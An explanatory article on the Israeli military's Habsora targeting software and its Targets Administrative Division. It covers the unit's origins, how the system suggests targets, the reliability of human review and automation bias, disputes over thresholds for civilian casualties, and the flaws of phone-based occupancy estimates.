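# Habsora (The Gospel) and the Israeli military's Targets Administrative Division

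## Why the Israeli military set up a unit to produce targets

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is software that Israeli military intelligence uses to look for buildings, tunnels, rocket launchers and other physical targets that may belong to an armed group. It combines data from many separate collections and suggests possible targets for an intelligence analyst to investigate. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used it operationally in Gaza in 2021, according to the IDF's web page *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last revised 19 October 2026). Habsora serves the Targets Administrative Division, a military intelligence unit set up in 2019 to find targets and supply them to the forces that attack them.

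Habsora and the Targets Administrative Division both drew wide attention in November 2023. On 2 November, less than four weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October, the IDF publicised the division's role in the bombing of Gaza. On 30 November, +972 Magazine published *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation with the news site Local Call in which Israeli intelligence sources described the bombing.

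### A bank that emptied in wartime

A target bank is a list of targets that the military has already approved for attack. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had kept one for years. The Washington Post reported in a December 2024 investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, that the entries gave exact GPS coordinates, down to a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. Some entries were people, while the fixed targets were usually command centres, lookout posts and sites where Hamas or Hezbollah made or stored weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023).

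Each entry took a lot of work. Analysts had to confirm it with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it before it was added. Someone then had to keep it current, because a weapons store could be moved or civilians could arrive.

The military built up its target bank in peacetime. The Jerusalem Post explains that in the Gaza conflicts of the previous decade or so, the supply of targets fell sharply once fighting began, because either the air force hit most of the best ones in the first days or Hamas and Islamic Jihad moved people and weapons out of the hiding places that Israeli intelligence knew about. Fighters who came out to fire rockets gave away new positions, but a commander's new hiding place or a new headquarters took much more intelligence work to find.

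Such a shortage is worse for an army that has built its war plans around air strikes. Asaf Heller, a reserve colonel who served in the air force and in military intelligence, describes how Israel's military came to do this in *הדרך אל הכישלון המודיעיני* ("The Road to the Intelligence Failure"), a book chapter on the site of the IDF journal Maarachot. He writes that after the 2006 war in Lebanon, the military concluded that a ground invasion was no longer the main answer to the rocket forces of Hezbollah and Hamas. An invasion would cause too many casualties, take too long, harm too many civilians and erode Israel's legitimacy. Planners decided instead to wear the enemy down quickly from the air by hitting thousands of targets a day from the start of a war. The air force developed the capacity to strike 3,000 targets in twenty-four hours.

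Once aircraft could hit that many places and sensors could collect material on them, the bottleneck was the people who had to interpret that material. Heller describes an industrial remedy, with a "target factory" to fill the target bank and a "fire factory" to strike the targets quickly. The idea predates 2019. Heller cites a head of military intelligence who argued in 2008 that his organisation would matter more to the army if it supplied both a rich target bank and targets found in real time.

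### The directorate of 2019

Lt. Gen. Aviv Kochavi made acquiring targets a priority when he became chief of staff. He ordered the military to create a General Staff Targeting Directorate, a "focal point" for all the units that acquired targets, so that it could acquire them faster on every front. Israel National News reported the opening of the directorate's first centre. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) reprinted that text on 14 March, so the two reports count as a single source.

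Maj. Gen. Tamir Hayman, then head of the Military Intelligence Directorate, inaugurated the centre that week at the Gelilot base, just north of Tel Aviv. It had been running for about a month and was giving priority to the south on Kochavi's orders, to prepare for fighting in Gaza. The centre would also use the intelligence directorate's data science and machine learning to acquire targets, which IsraelDefense presents as a first. Hayman seems to have expected concern that faster work would be less careful, and said, "Along with the quantity, our job is to not disappoint in quality".

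JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* (2022) reports a speech in which Kochavi said that the centre had needed almost no new sensors because it connected existing ones to artificial intelligence. He argued that good intelligence and long-range precision fire spared Israeli soldiers bloody ground manoeuvres and reduced civilian deaths on the other side. In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, a 2023 interview, he recalled that a senior general had objected at the start, telling him, "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars." Kochavi said he went back to the general after the fighting of May 2021 and asked him what he had been saying.

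The unit has several English names, mostly because Heller calls it a *minhelet*, which translators translate as either "administration" or "directorate". The Targets Administrative Division, the Targeting Directorate and the Target Directorate are all the same body. "Targeting Center" and "Targets Center" properly mean the premises where its people work, but reporters often use them for the unit itself.

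Sources also differ on when the directorate was founded and where it was located. Kochavi told Ynet in 2023 that it was three years old, which would mean it was founded in 2020. The reports printed in March 2019 are better evidence than a recollection, and JNS also gives March 2019. He may have been counting from when the whole directorate was in place, since the Gelilot centre opened while the military was still setting it up. The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald places a newly created targets centre at the Nevatim air base, in the south of the country. The most likely explanation is that there were several centres, since a reporter for The Jerusalem Post visited "one of the target centers" during the ground offensive of 2023.

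Accounts of the unit's size are roughly consistent. Kochavi said it had hundreds of officers and soldiers, and the Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the first days of the 2023 war.

### Yossi Sariel and "The Human-Machine Team"

Yossi Sariel, the officer whom the Washington Post credits with championing Habsora, spent a sabbatical year, at least part of it in 2019, at the National Defense University, a Pentagon-funded institution in Washington. There he wrote "The Human-Machine Team: How to Create Synergy Between Human and Artificial Intelligence", which he published under a pen name. The Gelilot centre was already at work by February 2019, so the book is very unlikely to have given Kochavi the idea. It is better read as an influential officer's view of how he wanted to develop that idea.

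According to the NZ Herald's account of his book, Sariel proposed that algorithms could pick out lone attackers in advance from phone locations, social media posts, drone footage and intercepted messages. He also proposed that armies could build target banks holding the names, locations and behaviour patterns of thousands of suspects. He thought that within five years such technology could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. In wartime, its main use would be to "blast open" what he called the "human bottleneck" in producing targets. Heller describes the same obstacle but draws very different lessons from it.

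In the summer of 2020, Kochavi chose Sariel to lead Unit 8200, and he took command in February 2021. The unit had by then been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. Sariel sped up the work and reorganised it into what commanders called "AI factories", whose algorithms fed predictions to the rest of the intelligence chain. A former military official told the Washington Post the reasoning was that the intelligence directorate had taken years to build its target bank, so it made sense to train a machine to imitate the targeting officer.

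A larger stock of targets did not end the shortages. Ynet's *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* reported that intelligence officials said they had almost depleted the Gaza target bank in May 2021, at the end of an eleven-day war in which the military used the directorate and its software. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the bank ran low after 7 October 2023 and that the military turned to Habsora to refill it while the bombing went on. In November 2023, the IDF advertised its ability to find new targets during the fighting.

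### The announcement of 2 November 2023

About a week into the ground invasion of Gaza, the IDF released a video of exploding buildings set to dramatic music, according to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald. The IDF announced "a first-of-its-kind collaboration" in which the target factory sent real-time intelligence to forces on the ground, in the air and at sea. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike* reports the accompanying claims that hundreds of soldiers were producing targets "on a large scale" and that artificial intelligence and automated tools made the work fast and accurate. A senior intelligence officer said that in war "the enemy behaves differently and creates new opportunities".

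Accounts differ on how much the IDF credited to Habsora itself. The Washington Post wrote a year later that the military had announced the software had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The Times of Israel gives the same figure only as the number of targets the IDF had struck in the war so far. Defense Mirror's *Over 12 000 Targets in Gaza Attacked IDF*, which relays a social media post by the Israeli Air Force, credits joint work by the Intelligence Division, the air force, the navy and Southern Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Gaza. The last two reports, written closer to the event, support the more modest reading that the software was one part of a large effort.

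Defense Mirror also reports that, according to the military, the joint effort had eliminated thousands of enemy facilities and positions through precise strikes meant to minimise harm to non-combatants. Later that month, the sources in the +972 investigation disputed this account.

Ynet's *Seek and destroy* gives an example of the real-time work, in which a sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli infantry. The target bank's staff reportedly directed more intelligence resources at the squad and passed its coordinates to a nearby jet, which hit the squad, all within six minutes. A senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that the unit had helped troops destroy 150 tunnel targets on the first day of the invasion. The earlier Gaza rounds in which the unit had taken part were mainly air campaigns, and it had never before supported many ground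 units moving through hostile towns at once.

The same Ynet report, though otherwise admiring, acknowledges that the scope of the war caught the directorate off guard. Military intelligence had never simulated a full war against Hamas, even in an exercise.

### Targets and warning

The Hamas attack also took Israeli intelligence by surprise. Two former senior commanders told the Washington Post, in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason for the failure. Unit 8200 once had a "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could go over their immediate superiors' heads to brief top commanders. Under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60% of its people held engineering and technical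 jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier. One former military leader called it "an AI factory". An experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans to break through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

These people were well placed to know, but they spoke anonymously, after a disaster for which the whole service was looking for causes, and their complaint is more about data mining in general than about targets. Heller, writing under his own name, directly links the problem to targets. He writes that the Research Division, which produces intelligence assessments, and Unit 8200 once worked mainly to support decisions at General Staff level, including warning of war. In the past decade they devoted more and more effort to targets and to intelligence for operational units. Good officers went to target work because the leadership cared about it.

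Heller argues that producing targets narrowed intelligence officers' thinking, and he explains why by distinguishing secrets from mysteries. Where Hamas hides its missiles is a secret, because the answer exists and good enough collection will find it. What Hezbollah would attack after losing many of its launchers is a mystery, because Hezbollah has not decided yet, and an analyst can only interpret and argue. Producing a target means uncovering a secret by a fixed method. Officers who do it for years become skilled at the method but get little practice in the broad, critical thinking that might have shown them Hamas changing its strategy. Heller says the habit spread beyond intelligence. General Staff exercises that had once tested plans against a clever opponent became practice at "unloading" the target bank, and some officers came to see the enemy as a collection of coordinates.

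He grants that the work on targets made military intelligence more useful in war, and he quotes a former head of the Research Division who called the target branches a hen that lays golden eggs. He also says that it is hard to show that any long trend had to end in a particular failure, and he blames several other trends too. His account explains how an organisation could hold a great deal of information about Hamas and still misread it, but it cannot establish that a service less absorbed in targets would have read it correctly.

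Defenders of the change have mostly discussed its effect on strikes, without addressing whether an analyst with a warning could get a hearing in 2023. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom Israeli military intelligence briefed on its AI in 2021, told the Washington Post that finding enemy capabilities faster makes for a shorter war with fewer casualties. The IDF told the newspaper in a statement that the tools had made a human-led process more accurate and had minimised collateral damage. Sariel and Kochavi declined to comment.

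But Kochavi made a broader claim for the strategy in his 2022 speech. According to JNS, he said that force guided by precise intelligence had given southern Israel two of its quietest years, and that Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks. Hamas attacked less than a year later. Heller thinks that confidence came partly from the sense of power in being able to destroy so many targets. He would still keep the collection and processing abilities that the military built in those years, but he wants intelligence officers to spend less time on what he calls the retail trade in targets and more on interpretation and dispute.

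## How Habsora turns intelligence into a suggested target

Habsora draws on unusually dense intelligence collection. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, explains in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that aircraft can watch Gaza nearly all the time because militants there have almost no air defences. The IDF says it may identify targets from satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, air and ground sensors, enemy military documents and open-source material. According to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald, the military collected billions of signals from intercepts, drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors, and paired them with databases of phone numbers, social media profiles, known contacts, chat groups and internal documents.

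### The pool

Soldiers search this material through a repository that the military calls "the pool". It goes back to the 2006 war in Lebanon, when communication failures while fighting Hezbollah led the military to rethink how it shared information. At that time, intelligence units did not usually pass what they knew to soldiers on the battlefield. According to the NZ Herald, Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's spy agency, built the pool to keep all military intelligence in one place.

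The unit still needed a way to read the intelligence it had combined. Engineers tried off-the-shelf tools that translated and analysed Arabic and Farsi. The unit's leaders debated hiring a contractor, such as the data-mining firm Palantir, but chose to build their own software. The military later paid for cloud computing that could run the algorithms quickly, mainly because it expected a war with Hezbollah in the north.

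The IDF says its tools draw on sources that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, but people cannot have looked at every item. RUSI's Sylvia says there is too much raw data to clean by hand, so militaries typically use machine learning to sort it, pick out vehicles or rocket launches and convert it into common formats. Other software has probably filtered the material before it reaches Habsora.

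### From many estimates to one location

Habsora draws on estimates from hundreds of predictive algorithms, which Unit 8200's divisions built for particular purposes. The NZ Herald account calls it an "umbrella system". Related programs include Alchemist, Depth of Wisdom, and Flow, which lets soldiers query several datasets.

Sylvia describes in general terms how such a collection of models can work. One model might recognise voices, another weapons in a photograph and another a particular radio signal. Each returns a likelihood, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the software reports a find. A lower threshold catches more real sites but also flags more innocent ones. The IDF has not published Habsora's thresholds or explained how the system combines the estimates.

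An analyst then queries the system, which returns the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites. The analyst can also open a prediction to see the information that led to it. The IDF describes this step more cautiously, saying Habsora suggests that the analyst concentrate on certain physical objects because they are more likely to be linked to an armed group. An analyst must vet the suggestion and an officer must approve it before it becomes a target.

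The advocacy group Human Rights Watch thinks Habsora probably relies on positive unlabeled learning. Developers give a program examples they believe are positive, such as known rocket sites, along with a much larger set of unlabelled cases. The program learns what the known examples have in common and looks for the same features in the rest. The group's evidence is a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The unit plausibly used the same method for buildings, since it had a bank of known sites to learn from, but the presentation was about people.

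### Finding a buried rocket launcher

The most detailed public example concerns rockets that Hamas buried in farmland. A former military officer who worked on the systems told the Washington Post that Hamas militants used a specific type of fabric to hide the digging. Developers trained an image recognition algorithm to find that fabric in thousands of satellite photographs. The software could also compare years of images and detect tiny changes in a field that suggested a buried launcher or a new tunnel. According to the NZ Herald, the officer said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

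The software reduces the time spent searching, but an analyst still has to check whether there is a launcher under a patch of ground it has marked, because a farmer could own similar cloth or dig a hole for another reason. The officer didn't say how many of the marked places turned out to have launchers, and the estimate of time saved comes from someone who helped develop the tools.

This kind of software is also well suited to finding buried launchers, because they leave physical signs that are visible from above. A flat that Hamas uses as an office may look like every other flat in the building, so the software would have to rely more on phones, contacts and conversations to find it, and these are harder to interpret.

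### Buildings and people

Habsora helps the military target fixed objects such as buildings, while a separate system, Lavender, helps it target people (Sylvia, 2025, *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*). The military developed Lavender in 2020, and three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that it scores how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that links information about operatives, and says that being included in it is not enough to make a person a target.

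Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Habsora automatically recommends attacks on private homes where suspected Hamas or Islamic Jihad operatives live. Each target is a building, but it is chosen because of a person who lives there, so the recommendation depends on an earlier judgement about who that person is. Lavender could supply that judgement. The Washington Post's sources said that estimates from various algorithms flowed into Habsora, but the newspaper did not specify whether Lavender's scores were among them. If they were, a mistake about a person could lead Habsora to suggest bombing a house even when the location data were accurate.

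Some later accounts make the difference less clear. Human Rights Watch writes that Habsora identifies tunnels, family homes and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings that, according to +972's sources, the military strikes mainly to put pressure on civilians. But +972 had used those categories for everything that Israeli aircraft struck, and it directly tied only homes to Habsora's recommendations. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post investigation, calls the target bank a list of "terrorists to be killed", although the bank also held tunnels and other infrastructure.

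The same reports often mention two more systems, which the military uses after someone has chosen a target. Fire Factory helps plan air strikes, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a person marked as a target enters a particular place, often a family home.

### "Produce" and "suggest"

The IDF has described Habsora's role in two rather different ways. On 2 November 2023, its spokesperson said that the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a RUSI commentary by Sylvia, reports that the IDF also said it aimed for a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's. However, in a statement published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF says that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own" and only help analysts find and cross-reference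 relevant information.

Much of the difference comes from how "target" is defined. Under the IDF's intelligence procedures, an object becomes a target only when a trained analyst identifies it as a military objective and an authorised officer approves it. By that definition, no software could generate a target, however complete its output. In ordinary speech, a program that gives the coordinates of a suspected rocket launcher has generated a target. Kochavi, the former chief of staff, used the word in this looser sense in 2023 when he described a "machine" that translated data into targets, though he was talking about the whole division, including its hundreds of officers and soldiers.

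The phrase "complete match" is harder to explain, because two recommendations can match only if they are of the same kind. The software must therefore have suggested something that an analyst could also have suggested as a target, not just a building to look at more closely. A match is also most informative when the analyst has not yet seen the software's answer. In the procedure that the IDF now describes, the analyst starts with the software's suggestion and then independently examines its basis. This is a weaker check on the software than two separate searches that produce the same result.

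The IDF also says the tools generate no intelligence that an analyst could not have obtained without them. In the rocket example this is true in a narrow sense, because the photographs already existed. But an analyst who needed a week for each search would never have found many of the sites in time to use them during a war.

The IDF's descriptions are compatible on who decides, but they leave different impressions of how much the software has done before that decision. Circumstances probably explain some of the change, since in November 2023 the IDF was publicising how fast it could find targets, and by June 2024 it was answering reports that software chose them. *Beyond The Headlines*, an article in a 2024 symposium on the war, uses wording that falls between the two, describing Habsora as a system that generates "possible military targets". It also argues that talk of a factory for mass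 assassination rests partly on misunderstandings of how a military functions.

### Could software create a finished target?

In his earlier RUSI commentary, Sylvia at first thought this unlikely. He argued that such a system would have to accept data in many formats, judge how relevant and reliable each item was, combine it with existing records and produce a usable target profile. It would reportedly also have to estimate civilian casualties. That would put it far ahead of anything comparable that other militaries had deployed. He allowed that it might be technically feasible, but doubted that commanders would trust it with so much, especially since it reportedly gave no reasons for its choices. They would want several human sources to check each target, which would offset some of the time the software saved.

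He expected a more modest system, in which software found patterns and marked areas of interest while people created the targets. Militaries had used computers in targeting for decades, so such a system would have sped up an established practice.

The Washington Post investigation, published about a year later, supports part of Sylvia's argument. Analysts still vetted Habsora's recommendations, and an intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on them. But it also weakens the technical objection, because an umbrella system can divide the work among hundreds of narrow algorithms. Tunnel coordinates are also much more specific than an area of interest. Analysts could see the information behind a prediction, so the software was less opaque than he had understood.

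His assumption about trust has held up worst. According to the NZ Herald reprint, two people told the newspaper that former commanders had met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200, and others feared that colleagues were giving the software's predictions too much weight. These were internal critics, and other officers may have been more careful. Still, it is hard to argue that the military would never have given such a system a large role when some of its own officers complained that it had.

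Sylvia later became less confident. In a July 2024 commentary, he wrote that reporting on Lavender and similar models had challenged many assumptions, and that such models could produce anything from basic intelligence profiles to actionable targets. He thought the number of strikes suggested that people were not fully creating each target, or at least not analysing each one thoroughly. The number is weak evidence of this at best, because a large staff, a target bank filled before the war and sightings by ground troops would also raise it. Sylvia accepts in both the commentary and his 2025 article that outsiders cannot determine what the systems do without access to them.

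The evidence best fits the view that Habsora gives the analyst a specific location and shows the reasons for suggesting it. The software has largely created the target if the analyst accepts the suggestion after a brief look, but it has only provided a lead if the analyst goes back to the sources and builds the case again.

### Slang and unlabelled reports

The errors insiders have described mostly concern language. Two former senior military leaders told the Washington Post that an internal audit found some of the AI systems that processed Arabic were inaccurate and failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. Two people also described an audit that found a language-processing tool made less accurate predictions than a human officer would have. The NZ Herald account does not make clear whether this was the same audit.

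Hamas operatives often used the word *batikh*, or watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. One person familiar with the work asked, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" Flagging every mention buries analysts in useless intercepts, but ignoring the word means missing the ones about bombs. The Jerusalem Post presents this as a finding of the internal audit, but the original investigation reports it separately, as an example of the limits of earlier data-mining tools.

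None of the sources reported that the audited tools fed Habsora, but Habsora's inputs do include intercepted conversations. If a language model misreads a call, Habsora may add that mistake to its estimate for a building, and an analyst who does not know the slang used in it may not catch the error. Unit 8200 had also cut its number of Arabic specialists.

The Research Division normally prepared daily reports that senior commanders used to review potential targets. An analyst could open a prediction and inspect its basis, but the commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the newspaper. He was not sure that the people who wrote the reports knew the difference either.

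This makes it harder to judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an algorithm flags a house because of an intercepted call, and a report also cites an analyst who listened to the same call. A commander could reasonably take these as two reasons to believe that Hamas uses the house, when there is only one. The IDF requires an analyst to explore each suggestion thoroughly, which should expose such cases, but a commander who sees only the final report cannot tell whether the analyst did so.

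### What the IDF has not published

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that outsiders know less about Habsora than about Lavender. The group found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the IDF's website that described a tool of this kind, and the 2023 article named Habsora. The IDF has not published the types of model Habsora uses, their training data, their error rate or how often analysts reject a suggestion. The rejection rate would be one of the simplest ways to judge both the software and the analysts' review.

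It is also unclear whether anyone corrects the models after a strike. In the July 2024 RUSI commentary, Sylvia explains that a military can feed strike results back into its software so that the model learns from false identifications. Without that feedback, the software repeats its mistakes and may get worse as conditions change. He found no indication that the IDF was feeding results back, though a secretive military might well do so without disclosing it.

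The most frequently cited error rate, about 10%, comes from +972's reporting on Lavender, a different system, and doesn't measure how well Habsora identifies buildings. Even an error rate for Habsora would need explanation, because when military sites are rare, a low rate of false alarms can still make most suggestions wrong. In a hypothetical search of 100,000 sites, 1,000 have a military use. If the software finds 90% of those and wrongly flags only 2% of the others, it will correctly flag 900 sites and wrongly flag 1,980, so more than two-thirds of its suggestions will be wrong. The IDF says that its tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of errors. That may be true, but it has released no test results that would let others check.

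## How people review a suggestion and approve a strike

The IDF relies on people to catch Habsora's mistakes. Under the IDF's procedures, an analyst examines a suggestion to determine whether the object is a military objective, meaning that its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. An authorised intelligence officer can then approve it as a target, but an operational commander decides whether to strike.

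Once an analyst has identified a military objective, the commander has to decide whether attacking it would be proportionate. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Bombing a house where Hamas stores rockets may therefore be unlawful while three families are asleep upstairs, even if the house is a military objective. IDF procedures require an individual assessment of the expected harm and advantage for every strike, and they do not permit strikes "on a category basis". The law sets no numerical limit for "excessive" harm. This leaves officers significant discretion, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024).

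In i24NEWS's *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official described a longer sequence of seven stages. After the analyst and the verifying officer have finished, planners outside intelligence choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect. Military lawyers review the plan and can impose conditions or send it back. The commander then decides. Shortly before the strike, staff check new surveillance or intelligence and can still cancel. A separate unit reviews the result afterwards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the air force in some cases diverted missiles already in flight because civilians had appeared near the target.

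The later stages mostly protect against a bad strike on a real target, and protect less well against a strike on a wrongly identified one. If the file wrongly describes a flat as a Hamas office, the lawyer will assess the legality of bombing a Hamas office, and the commander will weigh the advantage of destroying one. New surveillance might expose the mistake, but otherwise the analyst and the intelligence officer are best placed to find it.

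### The testimony in the +972 investigation

For his November 2023 investigation in +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed seven people who worked, or had once worked, in Israeli intelligence. Some had served in military intelligence or the air force and had taken part in operations in Gaza. He also used Palestinian testimony, casualty data and IDF statements.

A source who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division said that staff prepared targets automatically, followed a checklist, and had "no time to delve deep into the target". They believed that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. A former intelligence officer said that Habsora allowed the army to run a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality. The officer said that a person would look over each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time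 on it.

That phrase became the investigation's title, but it is one former officer's description and refers mainly to attacks on homes. The sources said most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when fighting begins. Habsora's automatic recommendations of private houses therefore made it possible to find and attack large numbers of relatively junior operatives.

The checklist testimony is more useful for judging the review, because the source was describing their own work. A checklist can make a check more thorough, for instance by forcing an analyst to look for a second source, but the combination of little time and a reward for output is worrying. Kingsley's investigation later supported the concern about rewarding output. Five officers reported that many of their colleagues had been encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, though the investigation covered intelligence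 units in general, not just the division.

The sources were anonymous, and Abraham did not specify how many of them had used Habsora. Some knew the procedures from earlier wars and were partly inferring what had changed. Palestinian witnesses could describe what a bomb did to a building but could not know which person or software had suggested the target. On 10 October 2023, for example, an air strike killed 40 people in an apartment building in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. An accurate address was not enough for the strike to succeed, but the case is not evidence that Habsora made an error.

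The IDF told Abraham that it followed international law and attacked military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas placed fighters and weapons among the population. It also cited its warnings, including more than 25,000 live phone conversations. Some of Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangered civilians. The IDF did not address the individual attacks he asked about, and its points about warnings and legality do not answer the complaint that analysts had too little time.

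### Three minutes or five hours

The best available figure for review time comes from a Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald, which reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Habsora and Lavender. At those rates, one analyst could finish between one and 160 checks in an eight-hour shift. The Post gave no typical time and did not separate the two systems. Reports of checks lasting under a minute concern Lavender, as does the Post's account of the military requiring fewer human sources early in the war, so neither shows how carefully analysts reviewed Habsora's suggestions.

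Three minutes might be enough to confirm a rocket launcher in a fresh photograph, but it is very little time to establish from intercepted calls that Hamas uses a particular flat. Kingsley also found that intelligence units used automated systems, including Habsora, differently during the first weeks of the war. At least eight officers told the newspaper that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit, though the military said that officers always verified the systems' output.

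Even an analyst with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and discount evidence against it. In the RUSI article on the IDF's use of AI, Sylvia lists this bias, fatigue and pressure for quantity as reasons reviews may be shallow. The analyst starts from Habsora's suggestion and so sees the case for the target first. Someone who is tired and expected to produce more targets has good reason to stop once that case looks convincing.

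The IDF says that human rules govern the process and that a suggestion from Habsora cannot be the sole basis for a target. Officials also told Ynet that they had rejected hundreds of targets to protect civilians and hostages, and that every officer involved could halt a strike. Those rejections are evidence that approval was not a formality, but they concerned who might die in a strike, which is a separate question from whether Habsora had identified the right building.

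Requiring a person to decide does not remove automation bias, because the bias affects how people decide. An analyst could open every source, complete every step and still lean towards the suggestion. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that a human signature reveals very little when there are thousands of targets. The IDF could test this by mixing known false suggestions in with real ones and counting how many its analysts caught. It has not said how often officers overrode AI recommendations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

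### "Collateral Damage 5"

Before approving a strike, the commander needs a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage the strike will cause. Five of Abraham's sources said that Israeli intelligence knew in advance how many civilians might die in an attack on a private home and recorded the number in the target file.

One source said that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers had authority to strike every target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations remembered a stricter practice, under which a house marked with a five was approved only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. He believed that the military could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, though he was not speaking from his own work in the current war.

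Kingsley found a similar scale in Israeli military protocols. Level Zero allowed no risk to civilians, Level One up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to twenty. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five civilians and only rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, an order made Level Three the standard and authorized mid-ranking officers to use it, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. In November, the military halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

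The IDF (2025) acknowledged that it had changed its regulations but rejected this description of them. It said the thresholds determine which level of command may approve a strike, with higher estimates requiring more senior approval. A commander below the threshold must still assess proportionality. In October 2026 the IDF repeated that its directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*).

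On paper, the two accounts are more similar than they seem. Suppose strikes on two houses are each expected to kill four people, and that a commander directing rocket fire lives in one house and a junior member with no important role lives in the other. Under either account, a mid-ranking officer can approve both strikes without asking anyone more senior. Under the IDF's rules, however, the officer should consider refusing the second strike because its military advantage is much smaller. In the practice Abraham's source described, the estimated number of deaths alone would have been enough to approve both.

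The IDF could support its account with records of strikes that officers refused even though the estimate was below the threshold. The hundreds of rejections that officials mentioned to Ynet may include some, but the officials gave neither the estimates nor the total number of proposals. The Jerusalem Post has also reported that any formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official never meant automatic approval. That report supports the IDF's main point, but it also suggests that the military sometimes set a number for each kind of target, which officers could easily come to apply out of habit, whatever the directive says.

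Accounts of the largest strikes differ more sharply. One of Abraham's sources said commanders had knowingly approved the deaths of hundreds of civilians to kill a single Hamas leader, and four officers told Kingsley that senior generals or politicians had occasionally allowed strikes endangering more than 100 people. The IDF says it never authorised such an attack when the only aim was to kill one commander, but accepts that it struck senior figures who were with other fighters at important military sites, despite the possibility of many casualties. People set these limits and approved these strikes, and none of the testimony attributes the limits to Habsora.

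### Counting people by their phones

A limit of five or twenty deaths is of little use if the estimate is wrong. In the most careful assessments, officers listened through a target's hacked phone to find out who was nearby, or traced the phones of the building's other residents. This could take more than an hour, and officers often didn't have the time.

A soldier described a much quicker method to the Washington Post. His unit received orders to use a program to estimate casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower to get the number of people in a district, then divided that by the number estimated to live there. If the occupancy rate was 25% or less, the building turned green on a traffic-light display, which was enough to pass it to a commander for a decision. The newspaper did not identify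 this program as Habsora.

Kingsley describes a related model that 17 soldiers and officials said was in routine use. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi activity in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

A hypothetical example shows how inaccurate these methods can be. Before the war, a district had 4,000 residents, of whom 2,400 were adults with one phone each and 1,600 were children without phones. Half of each group has left, so 1,200 adults and 800 children remain. Because 300 of the remaining adults have phones with dead batteries, the tower detects 900 phones in a district where 2,000 people still live.

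| Method, with invented numbers | Calculation | Estimated occupancy | People expected in a building that housed 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones divided by residents | 900 ÷ 4,000 | 22.5% (green) | 9 |
| Phones compared with pre-war phones | 900 ÷ 2,400 | 37.5% | 15 |
| Actual population | 2,000 ÷ 4,000 | 50% | 20 |

The soldier's formula counts children among the residents but cannot detect the ones who stayed. Even if every phone were charged, it would give 30% instead of 50%. Comparing the number of phones detected now with the number before the war avoids that problem if children and adults leave at the same rate, but it still counts people whose phone batteries are dead as having fled. In this example, the soldier's formula puts the building below the ten-death limit, while the true number of occupants is at the top of Level Three.

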